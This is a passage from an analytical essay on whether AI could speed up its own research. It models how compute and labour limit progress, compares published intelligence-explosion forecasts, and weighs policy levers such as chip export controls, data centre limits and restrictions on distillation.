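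Newer data allow only a partial update, because no company seems to have published both an index score and a measured gain in research effort for the same model. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 161 on the index, the highest score of any model at the time, so the gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now more than 16 points. METR's October study of Anthropic suggests that AI raised the pace of progress there about 1.8-fold. If research effort rose by the same factor, each point added less than 4 percent to it. Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model to be on the expected trend and well below its human engineers at AI research.

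The evidence therefore suggests that the loop through research alone is still too weak to accelerate by itself but is getting stronger. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the test, call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How the feedback can fade

Even an accurate test would measure only how strong the loop is now. How long an acceleration lasts depends on how the inputs limit research.

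With compute fixed and AI doing all the labour, growth speeds up as long as

φ + λ × (labour's share of the limitation) > 1

Here labour's share is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 1, it must be above 60 percent. If it starts at 80 percent, the loop's initial strength is the same for every value of σ, but its later course varies greatly with σ.

| σ | Growth keeps speeding up until A reaches | Highest growth rate, relative to the start |
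|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times its starting level | 1.1 |
| 0.83 | 120 times its starting level | 1.7 |
| 1 | No end | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, the acceleration is so short and weak that outsiders might never notice it. At σ = 0.83, efficiency improves more than a hundredfold before growth begins to slow. Under the minimum function, only labour limits progress until compute becomes the scarcer input, and then only compute does, so the acceleration would end abruptly. A single test result can't reveal this kind of fading, but repeating the test on several generations of models could.

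An acceleration can also fade because AI is good at improving only some algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI improves only A₂. The formula for overall efficiency, A, has the same form as the σ = 0.5 formula. If each process starts with half the cost, making A₂ ten times as efficient raises A by a factor of 1.82, and no improvement in A₂ can more than double it. A one percent increase in A₂ raises A by 0.5 percent at first, but by only 0.09 percent after the tenfold gain.

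The result is a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve A₁ too. If it does, another spurt can follow, as in serial limitation. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts mainly in work that is easy to check, such as making trained models cheaper to run, and less in designing new architectures. Large gains on speed tests are therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

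### Revenue that buys more chips

The ceilings so far assume that compute stays fixed, but a laboratory can raise them by spending its revenue on chips. In the timed example, a thousandfold gain takes 103 units if research uses fixed proportions and compute never grows. If the laboratory's chips grow as √A, and AI labour keeps up with them, the same gain takes only ten units.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to include money. Revenue can pay for research compute, which speeds up algorithmic progress, and for training compute, which makes models more capable even if algorithms don't improve. They don't put numbers into this version, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, and spending on chips rises in step with revenue. The research loop alone then has a strength of 0.56 with the fourfold estimate, or 0.23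 with Kwa's lower one. For the total to reach 1, each index point would have to raise the laboratory's revenue by about 4 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and the 16 points took Anthropic a little over a year, so revenue has risen by at least 7 percent for each point. On these numbers, research and revenue together might already be enough for acceleration at a single company. The calculation probably overstates the strength of the revenue loop, though, because some of the growth came from customers adopting AI that already existed. Laboratories have also spent mostly investors' money, so their budgets can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to their latest model.

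One company can also buy chips that would otherwise have gone to its rivals, but the whole industry can't grow that way. The industry needs new factories, power and data centres, which take much longer to build than an algorithm takes to write. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Eventually the size of the economy would limit spending too. Revenue therefore makes a permanent limit on compute less likely, but it probably can't raise the limit fast enough to matter in an acceleration that lasts only months.

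### What the forecasts assume

Published forecasts disagree partly because they assume different limits on progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate progress after AI has fully automated AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what would have to happen for growth to become infinite. Tadepalli models research tasks being automated gradually, and Jones and Tonetti model the automation of the whole economy.

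| Forecast | What limits progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Compute and labour at σ = 1, then a ceiling on software | Probably more than three years of progress in one |
| Tadepalli | Human-only tasks and the supply of AI labour, whichever improves more slowly | Runaway growth in 49% of simulations |
| Ord | The time each trip around the loop takes | Growth may speed up greatly but probably can't become infinite |
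| Jones and Tonetti | The hardest tasks to automate across the economy | Large gains come late |

Davidson and Houlden start with AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour therefore rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. They assume this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Progress then speeds up further if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles.

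Their median estimate for r is 1.2. They start from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and raise it to 2.8 because better training also makes models smarter, then to 4 to account for improvements made after basic training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy gains at new scales of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. Several of these adjustments are guesses large enough to move r across 1, so their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6.

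They also assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches a limit, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 after about a 70-fold improvement. This gives about a 60 percent chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year, measured at the recent pace, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes more than ten. These figures apply only if full automation happens. Without that condition, forecasters surveyed in 2025 gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines algorithms and chips, would triple by 2029.

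The assumption that σ = 1 matters more for the later acceleration than for the initial jump. The table shows the effect of the 900-fold increase in labour at other values of σ, assuming equal weights and no loss from duplicated work. The last column gives r, recalculated from labour's new share.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Labour's share afterwards | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
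| 0.83 | 10-fold | 20% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 30-fold | 50% | 1.2 |

At σ = 0.83, the bottom of Davidson's preferred range, the jump is still bigger than the median that Davidson and Houlden use. But r falls to about 0.5, so progress would slow down after the jump. Their forecast of a large one-off speed-up therefore still holds under mild complementarity, but progress may not accelerate further unless better algorithms also let experiments need less compute.

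Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, but runaway growth is still possible because AI keeps reducing the share of tasks that need people. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast that share shrinks. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If task lengths follow the pattern Tadepalli assumes, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

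In this model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. If it gets more efficient but can't do new tasks, people become the bottleneck. If it can do more tasks but doesn't get more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress. Both must exceed 1 for runaway growth, so the smaller one decides the outcome, as in the law of the minimum. The return is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Even with fixed proportions between tasks, the return for the range of tasks would be about 1.35, so a strict bottleneck on human work doesn't rule out runaway growth if the bottleneck shrinks fast enough.

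The 49 percent is the share of simulations with runaway growth, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. It depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Runaway growth occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out limits from experimental and training compute, which could only make runaway growth less likely. Task length may also be a poor guide to research judgement, since choosing a good problem can take a person a few minutes and still be beyond an AI system.

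Ord's argument applies even if compute and labour are perfect substitutes. The usual equations assume that every small improvement starts helping immediately. But a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

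In the timed example, when research effort grows in proportion to A, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 2.5 units of time. If each trip around the loop instead takes a quarter of a unit, A has grown only 40-fold by then, and it reaches a thousandfold at 3.5 units instead of 2.3. Growth still speeds up with every trip, but A never becomes infinite.

A minimum generation time resembles the fixed time in the ecologists' additive model, which no nutrient can shorten. Ord finds one such course quite plausible, in which AI takes the loop from human to machine speed, so growth accelerates for a while, then continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. This would still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

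Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an eventual explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. This applies to the 15 percent test too. A result above the threshold would be evidence of acceleration at current levels, but how far the acceleration continued would still depend on σ, the ceiling on software and the shortest possible generation time.

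The slowest forecast comes from economists who study the whole economy. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes Jones and Tonetti's figures, which suggest that output might be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones explains that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, the hard-to-replace tasks. This is close to single limitation, applied to the whole economy.

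These figures don't directly contradict the faster forecasts, because output can grow slowly while AI improves quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other valuable work. Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI but bring some dangers forward, since someone misusing AI could do great damage by breaking just one essential link, such as the financial system.

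## Choosing where to intervene

Speeding up AI research and slowing it down call for different interventions. Suppose only the scarcest input limits progress, and a laboratory is short of researchers but has chips to spare. Adding researchers would speed up its work, but extra chips would sit idle. A government could slow the work by taking away either researchers or chips, since research needs both, but a cut in chips would have an effect only if it exceeded the surplus.

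Under co-limitation, adding researchers or compute speeds research, cutting either slows it, and cutting both slows it more. If researchers and compute start in balance, halving both halves research effort at any σ. Under the minimum function, halving compute alone has the same effect, so halving researchers too adds nothing. At σ = 1, halving compute alone leaves 71 percent of the original effort, and halving researchers too lowers it to 50 percent.

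### Cutting compute

The table shows the effect of restricting compute when it has the same weight as labour and both start at 1.

| Setting | Output with half the compute | Output with 1% of the compute | Labour needed to offset the halving | Labour needed to offset the cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum function | 0.50 | 0.01 | Impossible | Impossible |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.02 | Impossible | Impossible |
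| σ = 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 2.2 times | Impossible |
| σ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 2 times | 100 times |
| σ = 2.58 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 1.6 times | 3 times |

At σ = 0.5, output can never exceed twice the level of the fixed input. If compute were halved, even a huge amount of labour would therefore only bring output close to its original level.

A halving has a similar effect in every row except the first. The effects of the deep cut differ much more between rows, and extra labour may be unable to offset it even where it could offset a halving. At σ = 0.83, for example, a laboratory can offset the halving with a little over twice the labour, but after a cut to 1 percent, even unlimited labour would bring output back to only about 0.3.

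The effect of cutting compute also depends on the starting balance between compute and staff. If a laboratory has twice as much compute as it needs for its staff, halving the compute leaves output unchanged under the minimum function but reduces it by 25 percent at σ = 0.5.

A single cut to a developer's computing power also causes only a limited delay. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a developer that loses half its chips and then grows at that rate is about seven months behind where it would have been. To slow progress by more than that, a restriction has to lower the growth rate as well.

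### Five ways to restrict an input

How much a restriction achieves depends on what can replace the lost input and how soon. In Lake 227, cyanobacteria replaced the nitrogen that researchers withheld. The table gives rough answers for AI.

| Restriction | Input it affects | What could replace it | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | All three kinds of compute, and the AI labour that runs on them | Rented chips abroad, domestic chips, more efficient methods | Months for renting or efficiency, years for domestic chips |
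| Limits on building data centres | Future compute | Other sites | Depends on power and permits elsewhere |
| Export controls on AI technology | Foreign developers' algorithms | Published methods, their own research | None for methods that are already public |
| Secrecy about new algorithms | Rivals' algorithms | Independent discovery | Probably months for most methods |
| Limits on access to data and model outputs | Training data | Other models' outputs, self-made data, experts | Short where a computer can check answers, months or years elsewhere |

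### Chip export controls

In 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced chips made by Nvidia, the leading American supplier. The quickest way round the restriction was for Chinese firms to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*, cite an estimate that these data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms.

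In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route. BIS (2026) says its new rule brings controls on remote access to chips closer to those on shipping them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

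Companies reacted within days. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the internet company Tencent warned that training its next models would probably take longer. Its rival Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans. Kok and colleagues add that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These expectations and postponed plans don't yet measure any loss of progress, but they suggest that Chinese developers had little compute to spare.

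If a laboratory with balanced inputs lost 30 percent of its compute, its research effort would fall to 0.70 of its former level under the minimum function, 0.82 at σ = 0.5, and 0.84 at both σ = 1 and σ = 2.58. Even at σ = 0.5, the laboratory could make up the loss by using 1.75 times as much labour. The 30 percent loss applies to compute for all uses of AI, though, so a company could protect its research by serving fewer customers.

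The rule may slow the growth of Chinese compute without reducing the total. Before the rule took effect, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected the compute that Chinese firms could use abroad to grow 2.8-fold during 2027, from the equivalent of about 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. By year's end, this would be about a third of China's AI compute. If the 1 million chips are about 30 percent of today's total, that total would have grown about 2.5-fold in 2027. Even if Chinese firms lost all their compute abroad, the total would still grow about 1.7-fold. This calculation mixes two organisations' estimates and assumes that the expected supply inside China arrives.

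That supply is uncertain. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek must wait over a year for the latest chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025. That is fast for such a difficult industry, but the figure overstates how much compute Chinese factories have replaced, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall. Part of the shortage is China's own choice. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

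Another response was to use compute more efficiently. In written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan said that Chinese companies turned to algorithms and engineering because they lacked the computing scale of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 model, for example, can work with a million tokens at once at a fraction of its predecessor's inference cost, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by CFR, an American foreign policy institute. CFR concludes that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace in algorithmic efficiency, but that a shortage of compute prevented DeepSeek from offering V4 at scale. The chip controls may therefore have held back the use of Chinese models more than their development, though less use would also mean less revenue for later research.

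DeepSeek may not have built V4 under the restrictions. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing to Chinese chipmakers but not U.S. ones* relays a claim by an unnamed American official that the company trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export ban. Reuters, which reported the claim, could not learn how the official knew. If the claim is true, V4 is weaker evidence that efficiency can replace chips.

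The harder chips are to replace, the more a ban depends on enforcement. If a ban leaves a developer with 1 percent of its former compute and smuggling raises that to 10 percent, output rises tenfold under the minimum function, about threefold at σ = 1, and by only 30 percent at σ = 2.58. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that people in the Chinese industry expect the new rule's effect to depend on enforcement and domestic capacity.

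Sources disagree about how well the controls have worked. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Eye on China says they have not created a significant gap between the best Chinese and US models. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips, so the size of the gap alone does not show how effective the controls have been.

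### Limits on data centres

Stopping a new data centre reduces compute only from the date it would have opened, because existing centres keep running. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* that put the value of American projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion. By comparison, OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

A local ban may also move compute elsewhere without reducing it. The chips intended for a cancelled site still exist, and their owner can install them wherever there is power and permission to build. The limit on compute becomes much harder to avoid if most places refuse permission or spare power runs out. Cunningham and colleagues note that if progress still depends on growing compute, even small obstacles to using AI models would slow revenue and therefore later growth.

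People who want faster progress can work on the same input by approving data center sites and power sooner. This helps only if companies have chips they can't run for lack of sites or power. If chip production is the limit, the additional sites would stand empty.

### Controls on algorithms

Algorithms are harder to restrict than chips, because anyone who has read a method can use it. One of the few attempts is MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a proposal that China's commerce and science ministries published on 16 October 2026. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad, or before a foreign buyer takes control of its owner.

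The draft leaves many routes open. It exempts methods already public through open-source releases or academic papers. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's explanation that companies releasing AI technology openly, or running their own data centres abroad, would get nearly automatic licences. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and online services, but installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

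The draft seems to be more about misuse and oversight than about slowing foreign research. Its bans include AI tools that write and alter malicious code, and its restrictions cover AI that helps find security flaws. A tougher version could have more effect. AsiaOne says that Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Even with that restriction, foreign laboratories with their own algorithms would lose little unless China had found something they had missed.

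A laboratory can also keep its own discoveries secret. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a method that doubles it equals seven or eight months of ordinary progress. Keeping the method secret provides a lead of roughly that length, though rivals may find it sooner. A fundamentally new approach could take them longer, because the average rate of progress is a poor guide to how quickly people reinvent a rare idea.

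The value of keeping a method secret also depends on who it is kept from. Many past improvements saved little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Hiding such a method from a developer with few chips would make little difference, because the developer couldn't gain much from it. Publishing it would mainly speed up developers that already have a lot of compute.

### Access to data and model outputs

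Governments can't recall text that developers have already collected, so restrictions on data mostly apply to new material. An important source of new material is the output of stronger models, which developers can use to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Transformer reports that smaller companies can effectively multiply their compute severalfold this way, and that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it illicitly. CFR estimates that distillation saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars in research and development, or even billions.

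Distillation substitutes for compute and research as well as data, so blocking it also makes a chip ban harder to evade. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that in November 2026 American companies tightened access to their models' outputs as the government tightened access to chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites a CNBC report that the two measures could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027.

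A developer that loses access to one model can use another model's outputs or generate its own material, which may be quick when a computer can check the answers. Limits on access hurt a frontier laboratory less, because it has no stronger model to copy.

Practical knowledge takes longest to replace. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher who expects data to slow AI research, considers an extreme case in which every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wears a camera and narrates their work. He thinks that AI developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, and that such delays could add several years to a takeoff. Nobody has tried this, so his estimate is an informed guess. But it suggests that anyone who wants to speed up AI in fields that depend on practical knowledge should start recording expert work early, since more chips couldn't supply that knowledge. Restricting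 the knowledge would be difficult, because thousands of people have it and use it every day.

### Compute as the main control point

One argument for concentrating on compute is that experiments, training and AI labour all run on chips. A chip is also a physical object that only one user can run at full capacity at a time, whereas any number of laboratories can use the same algorithm. The chip market is concentrated too. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, despite the export controls.

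This case gets stronger as AI takes over research. The table of cuts to compute treats labour as a separate input that a laboratory can increase when it loses chips, but AI labour needs chips too. If AI did all the research and a government halved a laboratory's chips, the laboratory could run half as many experiments and half as much AI labour. Research effort would halve at any σ, however easily labour and compute substitute for each other, because both depend on the same chips.

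However, better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. If efficiency triples each year, it makes up for a halving of training compute in seven or eight months. After two years, a fixed limit on compute allows training that would originally have needed nine times as much compute. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year, or by nine-tenths if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the rate given in one recent estimate.

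This argument is strong against a permanent limit but weaker against controls meant to keep one country ahead of another. If both countries find the same improvements, each gets more from its chips, and the one with half the chips still has half the effective compute. Efficiency gains close the gap only if the restricted country improves faster or copies methods and outputs from the other. So the value of compute controls depends partly on whether the aim is to keep everyone below some level of capability or to delay one developer relative to another.

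It also matters whether efficiency can keep growing when compute doesn't. Forethought estimates that efficiency grows more slowly for small training runs of a fixed size, and at that pace a restricted developer might need about a year to make up for a halving of its compute. Developers with fixed compute might do better by looking for different improvements. A shortage of chips did push Chinese laboratories towards efficiency, but they are an imperfect test because their compute was still growing and they could learn from American models.

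On balance, compute is the best single input to restrict for anyone who wants a delay of months or a few years. No other input is as hard to copy or affects as many parts of the research loop. The evidence doesn't support relying on compute restrictions to hold capability down indefinitely.

### Choices that don't depend on the model

Some choices make sense whether one input limits progress or several do. Increasing the inputs together is the safest way to speed up research, because doubling both doubles research effort at any σ. If money is short, testing a small increase in each input is better than buying a lot of one, because a laboratory could spend heavily on chips that its staff have no time to use.

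To slow research, a government should restrict an essential input that takes a long time to replace. It should check how much of that input developers have to spare and cut supply by enough to use up the surplus, because a small cut can fail. If one input limits research, the surplus may absorb the cut, and if several inputs limit it together, labour may offset part of the cut. The government should also block the quickest replacements, such as rented chips and distillation. It should review any limit regularly, because better algorithms weaken it and the scarcest input can change.

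These decisions depend on facts that only laboratories have. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could collect and, in their view, feasibly publish. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided, and how much models contribute to research.

| What a laboratory could publish | What it would help people judge |
|---|---|
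| Spending on staff, experiments, inference and data, by year | How much each input matters now |
| Training compute of new models | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | How far efficiency could offset a limit on compute |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI adds to research effort |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Whether experienced people are a separate limit |

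Several years of spending data would be much more useful than one. As chips get cheaper relative to people, compute's share of research spending should fall if the two are complements and rise if they are substitutes. Larger models could also raise that share by making each experiment more expensive, so the data would have to separate experiments by size. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish a price index, because chip prices fall quickly while wages don't, and the amount of compute can grow much faster than the dollars spent on it.

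Percentages would probably reveal less to competitors than totals. But a government that wants to limit compute also needs totals, because a percentage doesn't show whether a developer has chips to spare. Laboratories could report the totals privately to a regulator and publish the rest.

The November chip rule could also provide evidence about σ if Chinese developers published their compute and research results from before and after it. An equity analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. The start-ups would therefore lose more compute while keeping their researchers. If their progress fell almost in proportion to their compute, that would suggest that compute and researchers are strong complements. This comparison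 would be less reliable than one based on randomised budgets, since the new limits on distillation may also hurt start-ups more.
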